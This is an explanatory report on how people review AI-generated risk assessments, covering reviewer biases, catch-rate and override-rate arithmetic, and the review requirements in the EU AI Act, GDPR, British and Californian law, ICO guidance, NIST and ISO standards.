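# Human review of AI-generated risk assessments: what the rules require and what reviewers do

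## What an AI-generated risk assessment is and how its review can be measured

An AI-generated risk assessment is a judgement, produced wholly or mainly by an AI system, of how likely or how serious a harm is. Police forces have used such assessments to predict whether a suspect will reoffend, and hospitals use them to pick out scans that may show bleeding in the brain. Laws, standards and guidance usually require a human reviewer to check the assessment before or after someone acts on it.

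This checking is one part of human oversight, the wider duty to keep people able to understand, correct and stop an AI system. The interdisciplinary framework *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers. In a hospital, for example, a radiologist corrects single outputs as they appear, a system designer watches for declining performance over many cases, and a compliance officer enforces regulations and contracts. Reviewing a risk assessment is mostly like the radiologist's work, because the reviewer checks a single output.

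People often call human review keeping a "human in the loop". Strictly, the phrase means that no output takes effect until a person has approved it, but people also use it more loosely. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, point out that it can refer to supervising a model's training as well as to checking its output in use.

Oversight can be required and still be ineffective. According to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), whether it works depends on what overseers can know about the system, what they can change, and whether they have the attention and motivation to do the job.

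### Scores, written reports and part-filled forms

The simplest risk assessment is a score, given as a number or a category. In 2017, Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, deployed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool. It classified people as being at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending, and officers then decided between custody and rehabilitation. This example comes from *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. An officer reviewing such a score can accept or change the label, but must look elsewhere for the evidence.

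A written assessment contains findings, reasons and often sources. Gaube and colleagues describe a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report on a particular patient. Such a report may contain a dozen separate statements, some right and some wrong, so a single "approve" or "reject" is a poor way to judge it.

AI systems also fill in forms that a person then completes. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) describes a similar process in clinical trials, where AI can process reports of adverse events (medical problems that participants have during the trial). The system handles most non-serious cases alone and flags those with coding discrepancies, or with doubts about seriousness or cause, for a person to resolve. But if it classifies a serious event as minor and doesn't flag it, the event may go unreviewed.

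The phrase "AI risk assessment" can mean an assessment of the risks of AI or an assessment made by AI, and this report is about the second. Most of Kandikatla and Radeljić's paper is about the first. They rate how much harm an AI system could do in order to decide how much human oversight it needs, and people can do that without using any AI. In another of their examples, AI predicts safety risks to the participants in a clinical trial, and a researcher approves, modifies or rejects the prediction. That is an AI-generated assessment, which can cover any sort of risk. If a company has an AI system draft the risk assessment of an AI product, the assessment is of both kinds, and whoever checks the draft is reviewing an AI-generated assessment.

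### What a reviewer has to do

Gaube and colleagues use the example of an AI tool that analyses head scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. To review that output properly, a radiologist reads it, opens the scan and judges what the scan shows. If that judgement differs from the tool's output, the radiologist changes or rejects it. Finally, the radiologist records the reasons so that someone can audit the decision later. Gaube and colleagues call these stages monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and they include the written rationale in deciding.

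Review is hard to measure largely because careful and cursory reviews can look the same in the log. A radiologist who glances at the AI-generated probability and clicks "confirm" may leave the same entry as one who spent ten minutes on the scan.

Review can break down at any of these steps. Relevant information may arrive late or be scattered across several systems. A poor interface can hide a warning sign, and a reviewer who notices it may misread it. A reviewer who judges the case correctly still needs the authority, skill and time to intervene. The EDPS adds that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right.

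The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions rather than being a formality. If operators accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS considers the process equivalent to an automated one, even if a person signs off at the end. It calls this "quasi-automation", a term from a 2019 paper by Wagner.

### Four biases

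Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to miss problems that the machine did not flag. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s, in work largely about pilots and cockpit automation. In the head-scan case, a reviewer with this bias could confirm "no bleeding" when the scan shows some, or examine only the highlighted regions.

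Anchoring is the tendency of a person's judgement to shift towards a figure or judgement they have already seen. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974, and it is not specific to machines. Suppose an AI system puts a risk at 80%, and a reviewer who would have said 40% without it settles on 65%. The log records an override, which suggests independent judgement, even though seeing the system's figure raised the reviewer's estimate by 25 percentage points.

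Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine. The standard reference is a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey on people who avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), Zhuoran Lu, Dakuo Wang and Ming Yin note that researchers have observed both algorithm aversion and "algorithm appreciation", a preference for a machine's advice over a human's, in different contexts. It is therefore unsafe to assume that reviewers in general will favor or discount a machine's advice.

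Selective adherence means following a machine's advice when it fits one's own beliefs and ignoring it otherwise. The idea comes from research on public officials. Researchers worry that officials will act on an unfavorable prediction about a member of a group they already think badly of, but dismiss the same prediction about someone else. An official who does this can have a record that looks ordinary on average, and the pattern appears only when someone breaks the record down by each person's group.

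### Three rates and a thousand assessments

Organisations can most easily measure the override rate, the share of AI assessments that reviewers change or reject, because it requires only a log of their decisions. Measuring the catch rate and the wrongful override rate also requires knowing which assessments were wrong. The catch rate is the share of wrong assessments that reviewers identify as wrong, and the wrongful override rate is the share of correct assessments that they overturn.

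Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the reviewer's task as signal detection, the problem of distinguishing a faint signal from noise. A caught error is a hit, and a wrongful override is a false alarm. The hit rate and the false alarm rate should be considered together, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a hit rate of 100%, and one who merely becomes more suspicious will catch more errors but also overturn more good assessments.

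Take an invented example. An AI system produces 1,000 assessments, each of them either "high risk" or "low risk", and 50 are wrong. A reviewer approves 970 and overrides 30. Because there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong assessment makes it right and overriding a right one makes it wrong. The log shows 97% agreement, which fits very different reviewers:

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Right assessments overturned | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Errors left |
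|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 97%, every override justified | 30 | 0 | 60% | 0% | 20 |
| Approves 97%, picks the overrides at random (average result) | 1.5 | 28.5 | 3% | 3% | 77 |
| Approves 97%, every override mistaken | 0 | 30 | 0% | 3.2% | 80 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 50 |

The reviewer in the top row removed more than half of the errors. The reviewer in the third row added 30 errors to the original 50, so approving every assessment unread would have left fewer errors.

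In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) derived the general result for decisions with two options. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI is right and *A* the share in which people follow it. When *A* is larger than *p*, the accuracy of the final decisions can lie anywhere from *A* + *p* − 1 to 1 + *p* − *A*. With *p* at 95% and *A* at 97%, the range is 92% to 98%, as in the table. The range is far wider for a less accurate system. If the AI is right in seven of ten cases and people follow it in seven of ten, the final accuracy can be 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%.

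A high approval rate does not prove rubber-stamping either. A perfect reviewer in the example would approve the 950 assessments out of 1,000 that are right. That approval rate is only five percentage points lower than with no review at all, and the gap shrinks as the AI improves. A low approval rate can be a worse sign. Schoeffer and colleagues' result implies that anyone who overrides more than a tenth of the assessments from a system that is 95% accurate will be less accurate than the system alone. Even if such a reviewer caught all 50 errors, more than 50 of their other overrides would be mistakes.

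They also show that a reviewer who cannot tell right assessments from wrong ones will not, on average, improve on an AI that does better than chance. Such a reviewer does the least harm by approving everything.

### Two formulas

The first formula gives the share of assessments that are still wrong after review:

errors left after review = error rate × (1 − catch rate) + new errors from wrongful overrides

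The rate of new errors is the share of assessments that were originally right multiplied by the wrongful override rate. Adding the errors left uncorrected gives the total error rate after review. For the reviewer in the top row of the table, the total is 5% × 40% + 0, or 2%, which is 20 assessments in 1,000. For the reviewer whose overrides were all mistaken, it is 5% × 100% + 95% × 3.2%, or about 8%.

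Review reduces errors only if it removes more than it creates, which becomes harder as the AI becomes more accurate. If 5% of assessments are wrong, there are 19 correct ones for every wrong one, so the share of wrong assessments that reviewers catch must be more than 19 times the share of correct ones they overturn. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors adds more errors than they remove if they overturn more than about 3% of the correct assessments.

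The second formula splits the reviewer's accuracy in two:

overall accuracy = (share of cases where the AI is right × accuracy in those cases) + (share where it is wrong × accuracy in those cases)

The weights matter when someone applies an experimental result to a workplace, because experimenters often include many more wrong outputs than a real system would produce so that they have enough to study. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) gave each participant 12 loan applications, and the AI's recommendation was wrong on four.

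A reviewer might decide correctly in 90% of cases when the AI is right and in 60% when it is wrong. If a third of the AI's recommendations are wrong, as in that experiment, the reviewer's overall accuracy is 80%, compared with 67% for the AI alone. If the same reviewer works with a system that errs in 5% of cases, overall accuracy is 88.5%, compared with 95% for the AI alone. Readers cannot adjust for the AI's error rate in this way if a study reports only a single overall figure.

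Overall accuracy can also mislead by making different ways of using the AI look equally good. Schoeffer and colleagues describe two hypothetical changes to a decision tool, each of which raises final accuracy from 50% to 60%. After one change, people follow only 30% of the AI's recommendations, and every one they follow is right. After the other, they follow 90%, and every override is a mistake.

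### What makes these rates hard to obtain

Calculating a catch rate requires knowing the right answer, which is often unavailable outside the laboratory. Jakubik and colleagues observe that in real decisions people see only the outcome of the option they chose. If officers hold a suspect in custody because a tool rated that person high risk, nobody learns what would have happened on release. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing cases with known answers.

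Even in research, many published figures measure how much people follow the AI, not whether they were right to. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies chosen because they tried to measure whether people relied on AI *appropriately*. Eight also reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often people switched to its answer. Neither figure reflects whether the AI was right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists a similar measure for numerical answers, the "weight of advice", which is how far people move from their own first answer towards the AI's. A reviewer who starts at 20%, sees the AI's 60% and ends at 50% has moved three quarters of the way, whether or not 50% is closer to the true risk.

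Switching and weight of advice also can't be measured unless the person gives an initial answer before seeing the AI's. Participants did this in 20 of the 22 studies. Many real reviewers never give an initial answer, because the AI's assessment is on the screen when they open the case.

Studies also define "over-reliance" differently. It usually means accepting wrong advice, and Jakubik and colleagues measure it that way, so it falls as the catch rate rises. The formula that Raees and Papangelis list counts only cases where someone had the right answer and dropped it for the AI's wrong one, as a share of all cases where the two first disagreed. Two studies can therefore report quite different over-reliance for the same behaviour.

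The review of written assessments is even harder to measure. Raees and Papangelis note that the output of generative AI often has no fixed right answer, and that hardly any suitable measures for it exist. A report can also reach the right conclusion for a wrong reason, so whoever counts the errors must decide beforehand whether a reviewer who accepts that reason has missed one. The rates also give every error the same weight, whether it is a missed haemorrhage or a needless second scan.

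## Laws that define meaningful human review: the European Union, Britain and California

The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that supply or use certain AI systems to make sure that people can oversee them. In data protection law, human review instead exempts organisations from the special rules that the EU, Britain and California all have for decisions that a machine takes alone. To avoid those rules, an organisation must be able to show that a person really took part in the decision. A bank that scores loan applicants by computer therefore has a reason to claim that its clerks review the scores, and a regulator or court may have to decide whether they do.

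The AI Act dates from 2024 and applies directly in every EU country. The EU amended it in July 2026, and *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks the changes in the text. Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, which develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, or on the deployer, which uses it professionally. If a software company sells a credit-scoring system to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer, but a bank that builds its own system is both.

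### Which risk assessments count as high-risk

The Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that normally put a system in this class, and several of them are risk assessments of people:

- evaluating a person's creditworthiness or setting a credit score, except to detect fraud;
- assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance;
- helping police to assess whether someone will offend, reoffend or become a victim of crime;
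- assessing the security, health or irregular-migration risk of a person who has entered an EU country or intends to.

Annex III does not list motor or home insurance. Its entry on credit covers only natural persons, so company credit scores are also excluded. An AI-written report on the risks of a new app feature would normally fall outside Annex III too. Later sections discuss Britain's Online Safety Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which cover some reports of that kind.

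The tool that detects bleeding in head scans can count as high-risk under a different provision, Article 6(1). That article covers AI systems that are themselves regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products, if an outside body has to assess the product before it goes on sale.

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems on the ground that they pose no significant risk of harm and do not materially influence decisions. A system qualifies if its provider intends it for one of four purposes: performing a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has already completed, detecting patterns in past decisions, or preparing for an assessment. In a bank, software that sorts incoming documents by type would perform a narrow procedural task. Software that compares a clerk's recent decisions with earlier ones would detect patterns. It qualifies only if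 it is not meant to replace or influence the clerk's completed assessment "without proper human review", and the Act does not define "proper".

The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so a system on the list that does this is always high-risk. In EU law, profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person such as finances, health, reliability or behaviour. Scoring how likely someone is to default on a loan is profiling, so the exemption will rarely cover the tool that produces the score, though it can cover tools that organise files. *EU publishes landmark high-risk AI guidance as compliance clock resets*, by the compliance-training company VinciWorks, makes a similar distinction based on the European Commission's draft guidance. Transcribing interviews or routing files to a human reviewer may be exempt, but ranking candidates or identifying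 risk indicators probably is not.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. Those that claim it must document their assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to the authorities on request.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base classification largely on a system's intended purpose. The legal blog Data Protection Report, in *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), quotes a passage under which a provider cannot make a system "low risk" simply by adding a requirement for human involvement. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's reason is that a reviewer does not change what the system is for. The type of human involvement can still serve as evidence, for example that a tool only performs a preparatory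 task.

When the Commission considers adding new uses to Annex III, Article 7 requires it to take into account how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override it.

The draft guidance also affects staff who ask a general-purpose chatbot to assess a loan applicant. The Commission would treat such a chatbot as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for a broad range of uses without consistently excluding the high-risk ones. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing promotes them. Under Article 25, a bank that gives a lower-risk system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties.

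The European Commission published this guidance on 19 May 2026 as a draft for consultation. It is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission plans separate guidelines on how to comply with the high-risk requirements, which include human oversight.

### The ban on predicting crime from a profile

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has prohibited supplying or using an AI system in the EU to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits.

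"Solely" here describes the grounds for the prediction, not whether a person reviews it. Suppose a system rates someone as a likely burglar from age, address and family circumstances, and a police officer checks the rating before anyone acts on it. The officer's check does not make the prediction lawful, because the prediction still rests only on a profile.

The ban does not apply to AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a criminal activity, if that assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". For example, detectives who have a suspect's fingerprints from a burgled house could use an AI system to help them weigh the evidence. The word "already" suggests that officers should have the facts before they use the AI, rather than start with its rating and then look for facts to support it.

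Some tools estimate the risk of reoffending from more than a profile. Annex III lists them as high-risk, so police can use them, with human oversight, where EU or national law permits. A police force in an EU country that wanted a tool like Durham's Harm Assessment Risk Tool would have to make sure that its tool used more than a profile. The Act does not specify how much other information is enough.

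### What the provider must build and the deployer must staff

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. A provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

For the head-scan tool, the provider would have to enable the radiologist, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

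- understand the tool's capacities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the tool at all;
- stop the tool safely.

Everything on this list concerns what the radiologist is *able* to do. Article 14 does not require the radiologist to open every scan, nor does it generally require a person to approve each output before it takes effect, so a hospital could comply without keeping a human in the loop in the strict sense.

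The second item in Article 14 names automation bias, which is unusual because it writes a psychological finding into law. It singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, as most risk assessments do. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of this mention. One difficulty is that the duty concerns awareness, and a radiologist who knows about the bias can still accept a wrong result. Another is that the duty falls on the provider, while the hospital decides how many scans the radiologist has to read in an hour.

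The Act's strictest review rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it, and the system's log must identify them. EU or national law can lift the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could do a great deal of harm.

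How much a second reviewer helps depends on what "separately" means in practice. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated. A false match then gets through only if both miss it, which happens in 16% of cases (40% × 40%), so the pair catches 84%. The pair also wrongly rejects more true matches, almost 6% if each reviewer alone rejects 3%. But if the second reviewer sees the first one's confirmation and simply agrees with it, the catch rate stays at 60%. The Act does not specify whether the second reviewer may see the first answer.

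Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months, and tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Otherwise, they may organise their own resources, including how many cases each reviewer gets.

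Article 27 also requires public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of the listed credit and insurance systems to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe how they will carry out human oversight. A bank would therefore have to put its review arrangements in writing and, in most cases, submit the assessment's results to the authorities.

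The 2026 amendments weakened a more general training duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, they now only have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and do not have to guarantee any particular level. The amendments did not change Article 26, so the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must still have the necessary competence and training.

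### When the duties begin

Apart from the ban on certain crime predictions and the literacy duty, little of this applies yet. The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them by 16 months.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on predicting crime solely from profiling |
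| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems, such as credit scores (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Legislators blamed the delay partly on missing technical standards. A provider that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Providers therefore have no official standard for effective human oversight.

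A high-risk system already on the market when the European Union's rules start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities must still meet the 2030 deadline. The regulation extends this exemption to later copies of the same model, so a private lender could buy another copy of an unchanged 2027 scoring system in 2029, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 would apply to it. The law firm COBALT points out that the regulation does not specify how large a design change must be to count as significant.

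### When a score is already the decision

Such a lender would still have to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

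Whether Article 22 applies then depends on what "solely" means when a person signs off the result. In joint guidelines finalised in 2018, European data protection regulators said that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement. If someone routinely applies automated profiles without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

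The Court of Justice addressed a related problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). SCHUFA calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold the scores to lenders. A woman who could not get a loan asked the agency how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained the method in general terms but kept the details and weightings secret, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

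The Court disagreed, ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges were also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not use the rules on automated decisions to get an explanation from the agency, and the bank would usually not know how the agency had calculated the score.

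Suppose an agency sends a bank 200 scores below the bank's lending threshold, and a clerk refuses 198 of those applicants. Losing the chance of a loan is a significant effect. If the bank draws strongly on the scores, the agency made the decisions when it calculated them. Nobody at the agency reviewed the scores, and the clerk's signature does not count as human review by the agency because the clerk works for the bank. The agency therefore needs a contract, a law or the applicant's consent to justify these decisions.

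Whether Article 22 also applies to the bank's own refusals depends on whether the clerk had any real influence over them. This would be true even if the bank had calculated the scores itself. A clerk who sees only the score, has 30 seconds per case and needs a manager's permission to depart from it almost certainly has no real influence, and Article 22 then applies to the bank.

But 198 refusals out of 200 do not by themselves show that the lender draws strongly on the score. A different clerk might open each file, check the income and existing debts, and refuse the same 198 people because the scores were right about them. As the previous section showed, a careful reviewer of an accurate system agrees with it nearly all the time. The Court did not say how much reliance counts as drawing "strongly" on a score, or whether a lender still does so when its clerk has reached the same view independently.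 To tell the two clerks apart, a regulator would need to know what each one looked at, how long each took and what happened when a score was wrong.

### The British and Californian tests

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision is reached through profiling. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can specify by regulation when human involvement does or does not count. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, confirms in *Human review* that the Act's data protection provisions are all in force.

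The British test puts into statute much of what European regulators had already advised, but failing it has milder consequences. A British organisation can usually automate a decision fully unless it relies on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The bank with the inattentive clerk could therefore drop the clerk's nominal review and offer rejected applicants a proper one on request, which might be a better use of the clerk's time.

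California's rules describe the reviewer's work in more detail. They come from the state's privacy agency, took effect in January 2026 and give businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. They apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Technology substantially replaces people if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement, and involvement counts only if the reviewer:

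- knows how to interpret and use the output;
- reviews and analyses it, together with any other information relevant to the decision;
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The clerk who sees only a score fails the second condition, however well trained and senior. The bank must then notify applicants before using the technology, explain on request how the technology was used, and generally let them opt out. Instead of an opt-out, it can offer an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The clerk who opens each file meets all three conditions, so the rules on automated decisions do not apply to the tool.

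An earlier draft of the California rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, for example by producing a score that a person uses as a key factor. The agency removed this wording in 2025 after strong opposition from business. It would have covered situations much like the SCHUFA case, where people formally decide but the score largely determines the result. A review now meets California's standard if the reviewer analyses the output and other relevant information and has the power to change the result, even if the score has a decisive influence.

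| Law | What counts as real review | What follows without it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not defined in the article; regulators expect authority, competence and attention to all relevant data | Decision prohibited unless a contract, law or consent allows it |
| Britain's 2025 Act | "Meaningful" involvement, taking account of profiling | Decision usually allowed, with notice, human intervention and a right to contest it |
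| California's rules | Understanding and analysing the output and other relevant information, with authority to change the decision | Notice, an explanation on request, and an opt-out or human appeal |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence, training, authority and support, in a system built for oversight | Breach of the Act, from December 2027 at the earliest |

### How the British regulator would audit a reviewer

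The ICO's guidance on meeting its expectations turns meaningful review into controls that an organisation can put in place and an auditor can check, though the organisation has to fill in many of the details. Under the guidance, the organisation should log every time a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reasons. It should give reviewers adequate training, a manageable caseload and "appropriate time", and make them independent enough to influence senior decisions. Job descriptions should reflect the reporting lines. If another company carries out the reviews, the organisation should check that they happen at the right stage and as directed.

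The override log goes further than the AI Act, which requires automatic logs of events relevant to risk and monitoring but does not explicitly require a record of each override. The log would give an auditor the override rate, and the reasons would help distinguish a considered override from a random one. If the organisation logs only overrides, however, an auditor learns nothing about the wrong scores that a reviewer let through. The ICO partly addresses this by asking, in a separate control, for a log of review decisions in general.

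That control concerns errors that reviewers introduce. The ICO warns that a reviewer's inappropriate actions can create inaccuracies and corrupt the system's future decisions. It expects organisations to test samples of decisions and to have a way of reviewing them again, for instance if there is "one rogue human reviewer". Article 14 of the AI Act names the tendency to trust a machine too much, but the Act's oversight provisions do not mention this problem of wrongful overrides.

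The ICO suggests, as an option, that organisations run "mystery shopping" exercises, in which they supply deliberately misleading information to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful. This comes close to measuring a catch rate, because whoever plants an error knows the right answer, which is usually unknown. If a bank slipped 40 wrong scores into a clerk's normal workload and the clerk caught 24, the estimated catch rate would be 60%. With so few cases, the true figure could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower, but an override log alone could not provide even a rough estimate.

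British parliamentarians are less confident that human oversight protects people. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights listed the limits of human oversight among the problems with existing protections once AI systems are in use, along with a lack of transparency, the difficulty of tracing the cause of a harm and the lack of an effective remedy. The committee heard evidence about systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

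The committee also said AI systems are opaque, so it is unclear why they produced a particular result. A prison officer reviewing a risk category without the reasons behind it can compare it with the prisoner's file, but cannot find any faulty step that led to it. The committee objected that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to identify the risks. It called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. The campaign group Privacy International says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline for the government's response has passed without any commitments.

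### What the laws leave unmeasured

The AI Act requires providers to test a high-risk system against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand, and to state its accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. Articles 14 and 26 contain nothing comparable for the human reviewer. They set no catch rate, minimum time per case or maximum caseload, and neither do Article 22 of the GDPR, the British test or the Californian rules. The ICO asks organisations to document target accuracy rates and acceptable error tolerances when they test a system, but lets them choose the figures.

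A bank could therefore know from the instructions how often its scoring system is wrong, but not how many errors remain after review. Article 26 requires the bank to give its clerks training, authority and support, but clerks with all three could either catch most of the wrong scores or approve everything.

A legal minimum standard for human review would be difficult to write. A bank cannot use its ordinary records to calculate a catch rate (the share of errors reviewers catch) for refused applicants, because it doesn't find out whether they would have repaid. A minimum override rate would be easy to check, but it would push clerks to overturn correct scores. A minimum review time would rule out 30-second checks, but a clerk could still spend five minutes on a file without questioning the score. Testing reviewers with planted errors avoids these problems, and a regulator could require such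 tests without setting a pass mark. For now, they are only an option in the ICO's guidance.

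## Risk-management guidance: NIST, ISO, bank supervisors and a US state's sign-off rule

Standards bodies, bank supervisors and government agencies also publish guidance on managing the risks of AI, and much of it covers human review. Most of this guidance is voluntary or applies only inside the government that issued it, but organisations base their own policies on it, and bank examiners use some of it to decide what to ask.

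This guidance usually concerns the review of an AI system as a whole. A bank's specialists might test a credit-scoring system before its launch and every year afterward without looking at any individual applicant's score. Few of the documents describe the different job of the clerk who sees that score.

### NIST's framework and its list of generative AI risks

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for voluntary use in any industry. The framework has four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (establish what a system is for and whom it could harm), measure (test it) and manage (act on the risks).

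Each function addresses human review. Under "govern", an organisation defines who does what when people and AI work together, and its leaders take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. "Map" covers operators' skills and the documentation of oversight procedures. Under "measure", regular assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. "Manage" includes ways to switch a system off and to let people appeal against or override its results.

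The framework leaves the review procedure, the reviewer's qualifications and most of the record-keeping to the organisation, so a hospital could follow all of it and still have no rule about how a radiologist checks a scan.

NIST's Generative AI Profile, published as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It defines 12 risks that generative AI creates or worsens, two of which matter particularly to reviewers of written assessments.

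One is confabulation, in which a system confidently presents false content, or contradicts its source material or its own earlier statements. NIST attributes it to the way language models predict the next word from patterns in their training data, which can produce accurate or inaccurate text. The problem is most relevant to long, open-ended answers and to subjects that require expertise or knowledge of the context. Written risk assessments often involve both. In NIST's example, a confabulated summary of a patient's records leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

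The other is "human-AI configuration", NIST's term for arrangements in which people may treat a system as if it were human, become emotionally entangled with it, rely on it too much or avoid it without good reason. NIST names both automation bias and algorithm aversion in the definition, which is sensible because a remedy for one can worsen the other. For example, a prominent warning on every AI-written report might also make reviewers trust sound findings less.

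The profile also suggests that organisations verify the sources and citations in a system's output, test people's proficiency separately from the AI's capabilities, and track the results when people and AI work together. Separate proficiency tests could produce a catch rate, but the profile does not set a target for one.

An AI tool that writes risk assessments is an AI system, so an organisation can apply all of this to the tool. The framework has no separate review step for AI-written drafts, so a manager who asks a chatbot to draft the recommended risk assessment for another AI system can treat the draft like a colleague's.

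The profile also describes "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations use the same model for important decisions and so are vulnerable to the same failures at the same time. This reasoning also applies to that manager's choice of checks. A manager who asks a second chatbot built on the same model to check the draft may get the same mistake twice and take the agreement for confirmation.

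### Two ISO standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly publish AI standards. Organisations buy these standards and adopt them voluntarily, though a customer can make one a condition of a contract.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. The organisation must assess the risks and impacts of its AI systems, keep records of the results, and make sure the people doing the work are competent. Impartial internal auditors check the system, and top management reviews it at planned intervals. An outside body can then certify the organisation.

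The standard also covers outputs, though less firmly. Its guidance on responsible use suggests having human reviewers check them, with authority to override the system's decisions. An organisation selects the controls it needs from a list and justifies leaving any out, so two certified banks may review their credit scores quite differently. Certification is evidence that a bank has procedures and follows them, but not that its clerks notice wrong scores.

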